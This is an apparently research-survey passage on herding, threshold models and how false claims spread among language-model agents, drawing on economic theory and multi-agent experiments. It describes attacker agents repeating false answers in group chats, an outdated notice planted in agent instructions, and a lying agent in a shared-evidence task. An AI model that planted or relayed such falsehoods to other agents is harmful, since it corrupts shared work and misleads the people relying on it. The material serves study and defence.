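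So far, the private signals have been free. If agents have to pay even a little for a signal, only the first agent has a reason to buy one. The second agent's signal could at most cancel out the evidence from the first agent's choice, which would leave the second agent indifferent between the options and no better off than if it had copied. Everyone therefore copies the first agent. An AI agent might have to run a search or a test to get its signal, and if it were told to save time or tokens, it would have the same reason to skip that step.

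### Why rational herds are fragile

In the 70 percent example, the odds in favour of the herd's answer are 3.05 to 1 after the first two choices. The odds stay the same after a thousand more agents copy that answer, because their choices add no information. An agent that understands this knows the herd's answer is based on very little evidence.

Suppose someone now publishes a single new signal against the herd's answer, as reliable as any agent's own. The odds fall to 1.3 to 1. An agent whose own signal also points against the herd will then leave it, so choices reveal information again. By the same arithmetic, a weaker signal would be enough as long as it was correct at least about 57 percent of the time. The group may still return to the wrong answer, but it has another chance to find the right one.

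In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how occasional disclosures affect a long sequence of agents whose signals are right 75 percent of the time. Without disclosures, the thousandth agent is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one disclosure per thousand agents raises this to 0.86, and ten per thousand raise it to 0.98. A team of ten agents would probably see no disclosures at these rates, so someone would have to supply them deliberately.

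### Strong private evidence and the speed of learning

The binary model limits how convincing a private signal can be. Smith and Sørensen showed in 2000 that a group's eventual success depends on whether such a limit exists. Their argument, as the 2021 survey explains it, uses the logarithm of the odds, so that pieces of evidence can simply be added. Let R be the evidence from earlier choices and r the evidence from an agent's own signal, both positive if they favour A. The agent chooses A if

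$$R + r > 0$$

Signals are bounded if r can never go beyond some limit M in either direction. Once R is larger than M, no private signal can change an agent's choice, so the herd may stay wrong forever. Signals are unbounded if there is always some chance, however small, of one strong enough to outweigh any R. In that case, some agent eventually gets a signal strong enough to make it leave a wrong herd. Later agents can infer that this agent had unusually strong evidence, so its one choice can outweigh a long run of copied choices.

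AI agents sometimes get very strong evidence, for example by opening the file that a claim is about. But the theorem concerns infinite sequences of agents, and most groups of agents are small. Suppose each agent has a 2 percent chance of holding evidence strong enough to break a herd. If two agents in a group of ten have started a herd, the chance that at least one of the other eight has such evidence is only about 15 percent.

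Learning from choices is also slower than learning from the signals themselves. *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, 2017) shows that when every agent can see all earlier signals, the total evidence, measured as R, grows in proportion to the number of agents. When agents see only earlier choices, it always grows less than proportionally.

How much more slowly depends on how often strong signals occur. If they are common enough, the growth can come close to proportional. If signals follow a normal distribution, in which very strong ones are extremely rare, the evidence after t agents grows only as

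$$\sqrt{\log t}$$

By this formula, an agent that has seen 100 choices would need to see 100 million to have twice the evidence, while an agent that has seen 100 signals would need to see only 200. A group with normally distributed signals eventually stops making mistakes, but Hann-Caruthers and colleagues proved that the expected time until it does is infinite. A run of identical choices can last an extremely long time before an agent receives a contrary signal strong enough to break it.

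### When copies count as fresh evidence

Rational herds are fragile only because their members know that most of the others are copying. In Eyster and Rabin's 2010 model of naive herding, people miss this and assume that everyone before them acted on private evidence alone. The earliest views then count many times over, because every later choice they influenced looks like new support for them. People in the model can choose from a continuous range of actions, which would let rational people learn the truth, but naive people can become almost certain of something false.

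In the 70 percent example, a naive agent making the same mistake would multiply the odds by 2.33 for every agent in the herd, whereas a rational agent would do so only for the first two.

| Agents in the herd | Rational agent's confidence in the herd | Naive agent's confidence in the herd |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 84% |
| 5 | 75% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 75% | 99.98% |

In this example, naive agents make the same choices as rational ones, so their herds form just as fast and are wrong just as often. Their coverage curves would look the same, but they would respond differently to a correction. After ten matching choices, one contrary disclosure is enough to make a rational agent consult its own signal again. A naive agent with a contrary signal would need nine such disclosures just to become indifferent. The AI Village agents that kept looking for the nonexistent mailing list despite repeated corrections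 behaved more like a naive herd than a rational one.

Naivety does not always lead to lasting false beliefs. Bohren (2016), whose model the 2021 survey describes, assumes that some people never see anyone else's choice and so keep adding independent evidence. If the others are roughly right about how common copying is, they eventually settle on the correct answer. If they greatly underestimate it, they can become sure of the wrong answer. If they greatly overestimate it, they never settle, because a few independent choices are enough to make them doubt any majority.

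### Experiments with people

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the binary model with two urns. One held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters chose an urn at random without revealing which. Participants took turns drawing a ball privately, putting it back and publicly guessing the urn, and were paid cash for a correct guess. Each private signal was therefore right two-thirds of the time. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses made copying rational.

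But people copy less than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments of this kind. A rational participant should go against their own signal whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. In the 70 percent example, the third agent faces odds of 1.3 to 1, so a typical person in its place would not yet join the herd.

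This reluctance can help the group, though it leaves the individual somewhat worse off. Suppose agents in the 70 percent example follow their own signals whenever the evidence is tied, instead of flipping a coin. Each early choice then reveals a signal, so two matching choices always reflect two matching signals. As a result, cascades start later, after an average of 3.4 choices instead of 2.5, and the share that are wrong falls from 25 to 16 percent.

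Language models seem to rely less than people do on their own first answers. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared human chat groups with groups of three AI agents on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Everyone answered alone before the discussion. The agents followed majorities more often than people did and converged earlier, and their answers moved more closely with those of their peers. Human results therefore probably understate how readily these agents form herds, though the agents may not have copied too much, since people in the urn experiments copied too little.

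### Bayesian social learning among language models

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, applied the economists' theory to language models. In each agent, a language model reads a text and reduces it to a simple signal, such as whether the text contains hate speech. A separate program then uses Bayes' rule to combine this signal with the earlier agents' choices, and makes the agent's own choice.

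They prove that, with probability 1, a sequence of such agents starts an information cascade after a finite number of choices. This holds even if each agent also sees the private signals of a fixed number of agents just before it. The earlier paper *Identifying Hate Speech Peddlers in Online Platforms* (2024) contains the same result for agents that share only their choices. The theorem applies because the second part of each agent follows Bayes' rule by construction, so we can't infer from it whether language models that reason in free text herd in the same way.

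In one demonstration, agents using the model Mixtral-8x7B judged whether a user was spreading hate speech. Their readings were right 80 percent of the time. At that accuracy, and if both kinds of error are equally bad, an agent ignores its own reading once the shared belief in either answer passes 80 percent. Both runs that Jain and Krishnamurthy show ended in a cascade. In one, the agents started out giving the wrong answer a probability of 34 percent and still settled on it. Under the same assumption about errors, a wrong cascade should happen in only about 5 percent of runs from that starting point, so this run shows only that one is possible.

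They propose having agents share their private signals while the shared belief is uncertain, then letting them herd once it is strong enough. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best policy switches between the two at a threshold. A more accurate model also delays herding, since it takes more evidence from others to outweigh a better signal. However, sharing signals may expose users' private information, and more accurate models often cost more to run.

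They also describe how software can make agents count evidence twice, even if every calculation follows Bayes' rule. Suppose one agent adds its observation to a shared belief and a second agent updates that belief. If the first agent then reads the new version and adds its old observation again, that observation is counted twice. The effect is the same as in naive herding, but the cause is faulty record-keeping rather than the agents' assumptions about one another.

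### Where AI agents depart from the model

The binary model assumes that agents see only others' choices, but AI agents usually give reasons too. If every agent passed on its own evidence and all the evidence it had received, the group could pool its signals instead of inferring them from choices. Partial sharing does not guarantee this. In an example from the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, every agent sees the previous agent's signal, but wrong cascades can still last forever.

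Agents often fail to share what only they have noticed. Tak and colleagues tracked cards that only one member of a group had picked before the discussion. These cards almost always appeared in a later answer in human groups, but many never did in AI groups, often because the agents had already settled on something else. Stated reasons can also be false, and a planted claim may come with better-sounding reasons than an honest one.

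Agents can also give graded answers instead of a yes or no. A probability reveals more about an agent's evidence, and with enough possible answers a rational group ends up close to the truth. But adding only one middle option can leave the group worse informed. Suppose signals are right 70 percent of the time, the possible answers are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the penalty is the square of the error. Following the signal to one extreme has an expected penalty of 0.3, while the middle option always has a penalty of 0.25. The first agent therefore takes the middle option whatever its signal is, and so does every agent after it. Hedged messages may have a similar effect in a group chat, because they hide which way the evidence points.

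Some failures have nothing to do with inference. In Tak and colleagues' study, all three agents in 543 of the AI groups had the right answer before the discussion. A rational agent that sees two others agree with it has no reason to change its mind. Yet about 35 percent of these groups finished with a lower average score than they started with, so the discussion must have introduced errors. The groups used fairly small models, but a group of GPT-5 agents reached a final accuracy of 98.3 percent, which leaves much less room for such losses.

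The herding model's assumption of independent signals is probably the least realistic for AI agents. Copies of one AI model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, and even different models may share some of them. In the same experiment, all three agents started with the same wrong answer in 1,242 of the 5,700 AI groups, or 22 percent, compared with 22 of 424 human groups, or 5 percent. No agent had copied another at that point, but each then saw that the other two agreed with it. If three agents had independent signals that were each right 70 percent of the time, an answer they all gave would be right 93 percent of the time, but only 70 percent if they always made the same mistakes.

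## Thresholds and the view that several peers are needed

Threshold models assume that agents adopt a claim only after several peers endorse it. If so, a single attacker can't persuade them, however often it repeats the claim. This assumption is most plausible when the claim is surprising. One agent that reports something strange may be wrong, but error becomes a less likely explanation with each independent report.

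The groups most at risk under a threshold model differ from those most at risk under a gossip protocol. When two agents tell a third the same thing, the second message is redundant in a gossip protocol, but in a threshold model the third agent may adopt the claim only because both told it. Clusters, in which an agent's neighbours are also linked to one another, therefore slow gossip but can help a belief spread in a threshold model.

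### How one agent can decide the outcome

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

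If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Because the two crowds are almost identical, Granovetter warns against judging the members of a group by what the group does. He also applies the model to rumours, where a more credulous person needs to hear the story from fewer people.

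If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and r(t) is the share who have joined by round t, then

$$r(t+1) = F\bigl(r(t)\bigr)$$

The mix of thresholds also determines how fast a belief spreads. In the original crowd, one person joins per round, so takeover comes in round 81. If the 99 people other than the instigator all had a threshold of 1, it would come in round 2. AI agents that run on the same model with the same instructions probably have similar thresholds, so they are likely to adopt a claim at almost the same time or not at all.

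### When more links protect a group

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, made the threshold a fraction of an agent's neighbours. If the threshold is 18 percent, one adopter is enough to convert an agent with five neighbours (20 percent) but not an agent with six (17 percent). A single adopter therefore converts everyone else in a mesh of six agents in the next round, but nobody in a mesh of seven.

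A fractional threshold can explain why Baumann and Starnini's model usually shared the post about gun ownership when one of three accounts had done so, but almost never when two of ten had. Any threshold between 20 and 33 percent would produce this pattern.

Watts studied large networks in which each agent has only a few links. In these networks, a single adopter can start a large cascade only if the agents that one neighbour can convert form a connected cluster running through the network. No such cluster exists if agents have too few links, because the network is in pieces, or too many, because hardly any agent will adopt a belief from one neighbour alone. Just below the upper limit, almost every false belief dies out immediately, but a rare one takes over nearly the whole network, as happened once in one set of 1,000 simulations. Nothing about how that cascade started would have distinguished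 it in advance, so a long record of ignoring false claims is weak evidence that such a network is safe.

### Simple and complex contagion on a ring

In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) call a contagion simple if one source can be enough to spread it, and complex if it takes two or more. They count sources rather than exposures, so a disease that takes several exposures to catch is still simple if they can all come from the same person. If an agent has a threshold of two sources, hearing a claim ten times from one other agent has the same effect as hearing it once.

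In a hypothetical ring of 32 agents, numbered in order, each agent reads the two nearest agents on each side. Agents 1 and 2 start with a false claim, and no agent ever drops it. If an agent adopts the claim after reading just one agent that holds it, agents 3, 4, 31 and 32 adopt it in the first round. The claim then spreads by two agents in each direction per round and reaches everyone by round 8.

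If an agent needs two contacts, only agents 3 and 32 adopt the claim in the first round, since agent 4 reads just one adopter. The claim advances by one agent on each side per round and takes 15 rounds to reach the whole ring. Takeover comes in round 12 instead of round 6. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) gives the general figures for a ring of n agents, which are about n/4 rounds when one contact is enough and n/2 when two are needed.

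The two rules differ even more when we replace a few local links with long ones. In the table, the link between agents 9 and 11 first becomes a link between 9 and 20. Then the link between 25 and 27 becomes a link between 27 and 15.

| Long links | One contact is enough | An agent needs two contacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 rounds | 15 rounds |
| 9 to 20 | 7 rounds | 20 rounds |
| 9 to 20 and 27 to 15 | 6 rounds | stops at 17 agents |

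If contact with one adopter is enough to convert an agent, each long link is a shortcut. If an agent needs two, the first change leaves agent 11 with only one neighbour on the side the claim is coming from, so the claim has to spread round the other way. The second change blocks that route too. Agents 15 and 20 each read one distant adopter, which is not enough to convert them.

This ring is unusually fragile because it has no spare links. Centola and Macy also simulated 40,000 agents with eight neighbours each and a threshold of two. The claim spread faster when they replaced a modest share of the local links with random ones, but it almost always died out when they replaced more than about 10 percent.

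### An experiment with people

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested the theory on 1,528 people who had joined an online health community. He divided them into 12 networks and assigned each person six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Whenever someone registered for a health forum, their buddies received an email inviting them to register too. In six of the networks, a person's buddies were often one another's buddies, while in the other six the links were random. Each network had between 98 and 144 members and started with one adopter.

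After three weeks, an average of 54 percent of the people in the clustered networks had registered, compared with 38 percent in the random ones. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after a second invitation than after one, and a third invitation had a smaller effect. Further invitations had no significant effect, although few people received more than three.

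This is good evidence that clustering can speed up the spread of a behaviour, but accepting a claim in a chat takes almost no effort, unlike registering for a forum. Language models may also need less encouragement than people. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Feng, Hitz and colleagues, 2025) reports two choice experiments, recently completed by people, that were repeated with five language models. The models consistently had lower adoption thresholds than the people. In simulations based on these results, replacing even a modest share of the people with AI agents increased total adoption.

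### A small chance of adopting after one contact

The advantage of clustering depends heavily on agents almost never adopting a claim from a single source. In the ring that stopped at 17 agents, six of the remaining agents each read exactly one adopter. If each of the six has a 5 percent chance per round of adopting the claim anyway, at least one will do so in about 26 percent of rounds, and the pause will last about four rounds on average. Adoption by any one of four of these agents is enough to restart the spread along the ring.

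Eckles and colleagues proved that in large rings, long links speed up a complex contagion if people with only one adopting neighbour are likely enough to adopt. They also simulated the spread of a behaviour on hundreds of real social networks. A person with two adopting neighbours always adopted it, and a person with one did so with a probability of 5 percent per round. In all five collections of networks, randomly rewiring 10 percent of the links reduced the average time the behaviour took to reach 90 percent of people.

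Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, modelled spread in which each exposure succeeds with probability p₁ until a person has met a set number of different adopters, and with probability p₂ after that. They varied both probabilities. Random links reach more people, while clustered links provide more reinforcement. Even under the most favourable conditions they examined, clustered networks had a clear advantage in only 22 percent of the combinations where p₂ was at least as large as p₁, mostly those with p₁ close to 0 and p₂ close to 1.

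The advantage of clustered networks nearly disappeared when adopters stayed influential for the whole simulation. With almost any chance of adopting from one contact, the behaviour then reached everyone on both kinds of network, and it spread faster on random ones. AI agents seem closer to this case, because their earlier messages often remain in a shared history. Clustering is therefore likely to speed the spread of false beliefs only among agents that almost never adopt a belief from a single source.

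### How language models respond to more peers

Banerjee and Moghaddas, in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), measured how the number of endorsing peers affects whether a model adopts a claim. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a claim such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston" and told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim and that the rest had not weighed in. The model had to answer ADOPT or DECLINE. They repeated this for every number of endorsing peers, k, from 0 to 10.

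They did not need to sample many answers. Before a language model writes anything, it gives each possible next piece of text a score. Banerjee and Moghaddas compared the score for the start of ADOPT, ℓ_A, with the score for the start of DECLINE, ℓ_D, and converted the difference into a probability:

$$p_{\text{adopt}}(k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_A-\ell_D)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50 percent probability of adoption, and a lead of 2 for ADOPT gives 88 percent. The adoption threshold is the number of peers at which this probability crosses 50 percent, interpolated between whole numbers.

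The resulting curves were S-shaped. The first endorsements made little difference, the next few made a large one, and further ones added little. A plausible claim needed 3 endorsing peers if they were professional meteorologists, but 9.4 if they were known for spreading rumours. Less plausible temperatures needed more endorsements. When the researchers told the model that Boston was having a heat wave or a cold snap, the threshold for 22°C rose substantially.

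The agent's persona, the description of its character in its instructions, mattered even more. Credulous agents needed only one endorsement to adopt a claim. Skeptical agents and "hardened" agents, which were described as highly independent, never adopted any claim, even a plausible one that all ten peers endorsed. Such instructions would stop false beliefs from spreading but also block true ones. Only agents with a trusting persona distinguished plausible claims from implausible ones.

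A sum of separate effects for the claim, the source and the persona explained 92 percent of the variation in thresholds. Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that all three act through coherence, meaning how well a claim fits what the agent already believes. The results were similar for commute times and for a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. With Mistral, changing one sentence about a source's reliability could move the threshold by up to 8.9 peers.

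The curves are weaker evidence for a threshold rule than they appear, because the instructions for the standard persona practically described one. Agents with this persona were told to accept a claim if enough trusted peers accepted it, unless the claim was clearly false.

A naive agent from the herding models would also produce an S-shaped curve. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 100 on a claim and treats each endorsement as an independent signal that is right 70 percent of the time. One endorsement raises its confidence from 1 to 2 percent, five raise it to 41 percent and six to 62 percent. The agent would appear to have a threshold between five and six peers, even though it treats every endorsement as equally strong evidence.

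### Groups of thirty agents

Banerjee and Moghaddas then put 30 agents on a network and used the measured response to determine who adopted the claim. The agents had six neighbours on average and were either clustered in a ring or linked almost at random. About 12 percent of them believed the claim at the start of each run. At each of the 15 steps, the software calculated the share of an undecided agent's neighbours who believed the claim and gave it to the model as a number out of ten. The agent then adopted the claim with the probability the model gave.

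| Model and type of claim | Mean final coverage, clustered | Mean final coverage, random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, temperature | 67% | 43% |
| Mistral, temperature | 83% | 65% |
| Qwen, commute time | 62% | 48% |

The researchers ran each type of network 100 times, and the differences were statistically significant in all three cases. But they chose claims of borderline plausibility, for which the network was most likely to matter. Their agents also almost never adopted the claim without reinforcement and almost always adopted it with enough of it, which is the narrow range in which Wan and colleagues' model favours clustering.

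In another set of simulations, a few agents had many more links than the rest. Clearly plausible claims usually won over most of the group, and clearly implausible ones did not. A claim between these extremes sometimes took over and sometimes failed under the same settings. Each run had a different network and different initial believers, which may have helped decide the outcome. Yu and colleagues found a similar all-or-nothing pattern in groups of agents that wrote messages to one another.

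The researchers also tested whether a consensus would last without outside pressure. They gradually raised the share of permanent adopters from zero to 40 percent and then lowered it again. The other agents could now drop the claim as well as adopt it. The group needed a considerable share of permanent adopters to reach a consensus, but once it had, every agent kept the belief even after that share returned to zero. The gap between the share needed to establish a belief and the share needed to keep it was largest for implausible claims.

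Removing an attacker may therefore come too late once the rest of the group agrees. However, the agents in this test received no evidence against the claim. Each was told that it believed the claim and that all its peers still did, so it had little reason to change its mind. The result shows that a belief can survive without its original source, but the test did not examine whether it would survive a good correction.

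Both models are small, with about 3 and 7 billion parameters, and much less capable than the leading models of 2026. The agents gave one-word answers, so they could not argue, ask for evidence or express doubt. The clustering comparison measured only how far the claim had spread by step 15, not how fast it spread.

### An experiment to tell the two views apart

The one-contact view and the threshold view disagree about whether a second peer adds more than the first. Suppose 20 percent of agents adopt a claim after hearing it from one peer. If exposures are independent, 36 percent should adopt it after hearing it from two. If agents need reinforcement, more than 36 percent should. With a strict threshold of two, almost all adoption should come after the second peer.

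To test this, researchers could put a new agent in a group chat with ten peers and give it a task for which a false claim matters. In the first condition, one peer would state the claim once. In the second, the same peer would state it twice, in different words. In the third, two peers would each state it once. The remaining peers would discuss other parts of the task. The researchers should not tell the agent how much to trust its peers, and should count it as an adopter only if its work relies on the claim.

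With 400 runs per condition, adoption rates of 20 percent after one peer and 50 percent after two would be very hard to explain if each exposure acted independently. Comparing two peers with one peer who repeats the claim would show whether agents respond to the number of sources or the number of messages. Repeating the test with four peers instead of ten would show whether the threshold is a fixed number of peers or a fraction of them.

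Researchers could then place the same agents in the 32-agent ring, with and without the link from agent 9 to agent 20. That link should make the claim spread faster if one contact is usually enough, and slower if agents nearly always need two.

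## How fast false beliefs take over groups of language models

When a false claim spreads through a group of language models, most of the spread usually happens in the first four rounds, and often much of it in the first. In small software teams, every agent can be relying on the claim by the time each has spoken once. In a ten-agent chat, many agents adopt the claim in the first round, but the number who hold it then levels off well below ten. Some groups correct more errors than they pass on.

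Much of this variation seems to come from differences in the agents' own knowledge. A false claim spreads easily when the other agents cannot detect the error, and poorly when they can already answer correctly.

### Software teams

Xie and colleagues tracked the outdated data migration notice step by step as it spread through their software teams. In the two chain frameworks, coverage rose one agent at a time as work moved along the chain. In the two star frameworks, it jumped once the hub adopted the notice and passed it to the workers. In the two mesh frameworks, which had three-agent teams, coverage reached 100 percent within about three steps.

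Coverage in the mesh rose about as fast as it could. If a step is one message, three agents need three steps to send one message each, so every agent must have used the notice in its first message. But a step may not mean the same thing in every framework. In LangGraph, one of the star frameworks, coverage in a team of four was already high by step 2, even though two messages can come from at most two agents.

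LangChain, one of the chain frameworks, was the only one of the six without full coverage. Its coverage averaged 89 percent, with a standard deviation of 22 points. With four agents, coverage in each run can only be a multiple of 25 percent, so a spread that wide means that the false belief reached every agent in most runs and stopped early in a minority.

These curves fit the view that one contact is enough. The second agent to adopt the notice had only one source for it, so that agent can't have needed two. But the curves would look the same if agents copied the first agent because they assumed it was well informed, as in the herding models.

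A second experiment helps separate these explanations. The researchers gave the notice to either the hub or one worker in each star framework and measured how far it spread.

| Framework | Notice starts with the hub | Notice starts with a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

A worker's claim can reach the other workers only through the hub. This should delay the claim, but the transmission model predicts that it still gets through. With β at 0.47, the value Xie and colleagues fitted to LangGraph's attack logs, expected coverage would be 54 percent after two rounds and would keep rising. Even if no other agent adopted the notice, the worker that started with it would be 25 percent of a team of four. The measured rates are below 25 percent, so either they exclude the first worker or that worker often didn't use the notice itself. In LangGraph, a worker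 speaks only when the hub selects it, so some of these first workers may never have spoken.

A single β can't describe both hub-to-worker and worker-to-hub spread. Workers receive the hub's messages as instructions, whereas the hub receives a worker's message as a result to assess. This supports the herding view that agents give more weight to a source that seems to know more. It also suggests that checking the hub's messages would prevent more harm than checking any one worker's.

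Both experiments put the notice in an agent's standing instructions. In other runs, the false claim arrived as a message, and final coverage without a defence was 80 percent in LangGraph and 76 percent in AutoGen, one of the mesh frameworks.

### A false answer in a group chat

Huang and colleagues studied chats among ten agents, up to three of which were attackers that kept asserting the same false answer to a factual question for 16 rounds. The honest agents received no warning and no instruction to check facts. The researchers tested six models on 143 questions, chosen because the models almost never gave the false answer on their own.

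Another model labelled the honest agents' private answers as true, false, mixed or uncertain, and only clearly false answers counted as adoption. An agent that gave a false answer might just have been summarising the chat, so the researchers returned to the final round with three attackers and asked the same agents for their own view. The agents kept 86 percent of their false answers, and coverage fell only from 58.8 to 53.1 percent, so most of the false answers were more than summaries of the chat.

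| Attackers among ten agents | Honest agents with the false answer after round 16 | Coverage including the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 44.8% | 50% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 72% |

One attacker caused most of the false belief's spread, and adding two more raised coverage among the honest agents by only 16 points. Average coverage stayed below 80 percent in every row, so by that standard the average group was never taken over.

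The false answer spread quickly at first. With three attackers, at least 23 percent of the honest agents held it after the first round in every model, and in five of the six models that share had already reached half its final level. The share then leveled off, at between 31 percent for HY3 and 76 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. With one attacker, the share started and ended lower in every model.

The plateau is hard to explain if every exposure has the same chance of success. The attackers kept repeating the claim, and agents that had adopted it rarely went back. If 23 percent of the remaining agents had switched in every round, more than 98 percent would have held the false answer by round 16, even if converted agents had influenced no one. The agents that held out for the first few rounds must have been harder to persuade or have been discussing questions on which the truth was easier to defend.

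If the false belief took over most groups completely and failed to spread in the others, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment, the plateau would fit a herding or threshold model much better than a gossip model. GPT-OSS-120B comes closest to what a threshold model predicts, because the false belief spread slowly at first among its agents but eventually reached a large share of them.

### Do converted agents convert others?

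Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the honest agents influenced one another. With three attackers present, an honest agent that did not yet hold the false answer had a 9 percent chance of adopting it in a given round if no other honest agent held it, and a 66 percent chance if five or more did. They conclude that attackers start the spread of the false answer and honest agents then pass it on.

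Honest agents probably do pass the false answer on, but these figures exaggerate their influence. Almost no honest agent held the false answer before round 1, but at least 23 percent switched during that round in every model. The average for agents with no converted peers is as low as 9 percent only because it includes many later rounds in groups that kept resisting. Groups with five converts were more often discussing questions on which the model was easy to mislead. Some of the rise from 9 to 66 percent therefore reflects differences between groups rather than the influence of converted agents. A cleaner test would continue the same conversation with and without the converted agents' messages and compare how many of the remaining agents switch.

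An agent's public statements are a strong clue to what it will believe next. The researchers looked at agents that held the true answer before a round and saw the false claim during it.

| What the agent did in the chat | Held the false answer after the round | Same, if it spoke first in the round |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the claim | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Endorsed the claim | 39.7% | 27.8% |

Agents that hedged or stayed silent fell in between. Because agents that speak late may already have changed their minds before endorsing the claim, the last column shows agents that spoke first, who had heard nothing new since their last private answer. The gap remains large among them, but endorsement may still be a sign of doubt rather than the cause of the later switch. Either way, a monitor could treat endorsement as an early warning.

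Agents that knew the truth rejected the false claim in only 61.9 percent of their turns, so they often left the attackers unchallenged. Agents that had come to believe the claim did not always reveal this in the chat either. In one conversation, the attackers claimed that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies, not Amsterdam. An honest agent had already accepted this in private, but in the chat it only wondered why so many of the others remembered Amsterdam.

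### When agents need one another's evidence

An agent with no evidence of its own can't check a false report against anything. *When Truth Is Distributed* describes groups of five agents that each saw part of a sequence of moves and had to work out where an object ended up. In half the runs, an agent that knew the final location lied about it. The researchers collected every agent's vote before the agents communicated, after they read one another's testimony, and after each of three rounds of discussion.

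Before reading the testimony, the agents cast more than 75 percent of their votes as "unknown". The honest runs and the runs with a liar diverged as soon as the agents read it, before any open discussion. By the end, most of the other four agents had found the right location in 72.5 percent of the honest runs, but in only 14.2 percent of the runs with a liar. In just over 40 percent of the runs with a liar, most of them chose the false location. The remaining runs with a liar ended without agreement on any location, so the lie also reduced the group's accuracy where it failed to spread.

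These groups used GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, which are more capable than most of the models in the other experiments. One exchange still caused much of the damage. This result fits gossip and herding equally well. Under herding, a rational agent with no private signal has every reason to rely on another agent that claims to have seen the last move. The result doesn't fit a strict threshold model in which agents need two independent witnesses before they accept a claim, because only one agent was lying.

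### How much comes directly from the persuader

In a large group, most agents might hear a claim from peers before hearing it from its source. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tries to separate the influence of peers from that of the source. It simulates 18 to 42 agents in networks copied from Twitter, with ten rounds per run. One agent argued for a policy statement, and in half the runs a second agent argued against it. The statements were debatable rather than false, so the results concern persuasion in general.

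After each round, the software measured every agent's stance on a scale from 0 to 1. It also recorded which posts each agent had seen, and whether each came from a persuader or from a peer repeating the persuader's position. The researchers could then estimate how much one more post of either kind shifted an agent's stance.

With two persuaders, the persuaders' own posts accounted for most of the movement. Over ten rounds, their direct posts against the statement were associated with a total shift of 0.22 to 0.32, depending on the model, while posts relayed by peers added only 0.015 to 0.053. For posts in favour of the statement, the direct shift was 0.16 to 0.26, and relayed posts had little measurable effect.

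Part of this gap would arise just from agents seeing fewer relayed posts. Per post, a relayed argument against the statement had between 11 and 40 percent of the effect of a direct one in three of the models. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had slightly more. Peers can therefore be persuasive, and they could matter much more than they did here if they repeated a claim often.

The results with one persuader are harder to interpret. The estimated effect of each extra post was close to zero, and its direction varied between models. But in the four sparser networks, 69 to 83 percent of agents moved at least 0.1 towards the persuader. The first post may have caused most of this movement, in which case the number of later posts would predict little of it. That pattern would not fit an explanation in which each exposure has an independent effect, or one in which agents change their beliefs only after hearing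 from several peers.

In the densest network, only 22 to 52 percent of agents moved that far. A fractional threshold could explain this, because an agent that follows many others gives each of them less weight. However, the researchers tested only one dense network, and the pattern reversed when a second persuader argued the opposite. They also set each agent's starting stance according to its position in the network, so they couldn't fully separate the effects of the links and the starting stances.

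### Groups that reduced an error

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, studied mistakes that nobody had planted. In 500 chains of two or three agents, the first agent wrote about a topic such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire, and each later agent revised the text after reading everything before it. They split the texts into individual claims and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that the evidence supported less. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.42 to 0.27.

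They also matched claims between consecutive texts to see what happened to each error.

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Kept | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Made worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Other changes | 5.5% | 5.4% |

If the two steps are independent, an error has about an 8 percent chance of surviving both without weakening. Counting weakened errors raises the chance to 23 percent. In the chains Xie and colleagues tested, by contrast, the outdated notice usually reached every agent.

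The difference is probably due in part to the kind of claim. A later agent can recognise an error about photosynthesis from its own training, but it can't know whether a company has moved its data. The tasks also differed. Jamshidi and colleagues had each agent revise the text, while the engineer in a software team is supposed to build on the architect's work.

The average overstates the improvement. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third, so later agents might have scored better simply because they were different models. The researchers also tried all six orders. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was about 0.33, compared with 0.42 when it wrote first. Reading the other agents' texts therefore seems to have helped, but the choice of the last model mattered too.

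Some true content disappeared along with the errors. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the chains of three, which the researchers attribute partly to deleted claims and to changes that made correct claims worse. They also describe longer chains and runs with planted errors but give no separate results for them, so their data can't show whether a chain would correct a deliberate falsehood as effectively as an ordinary mistake.

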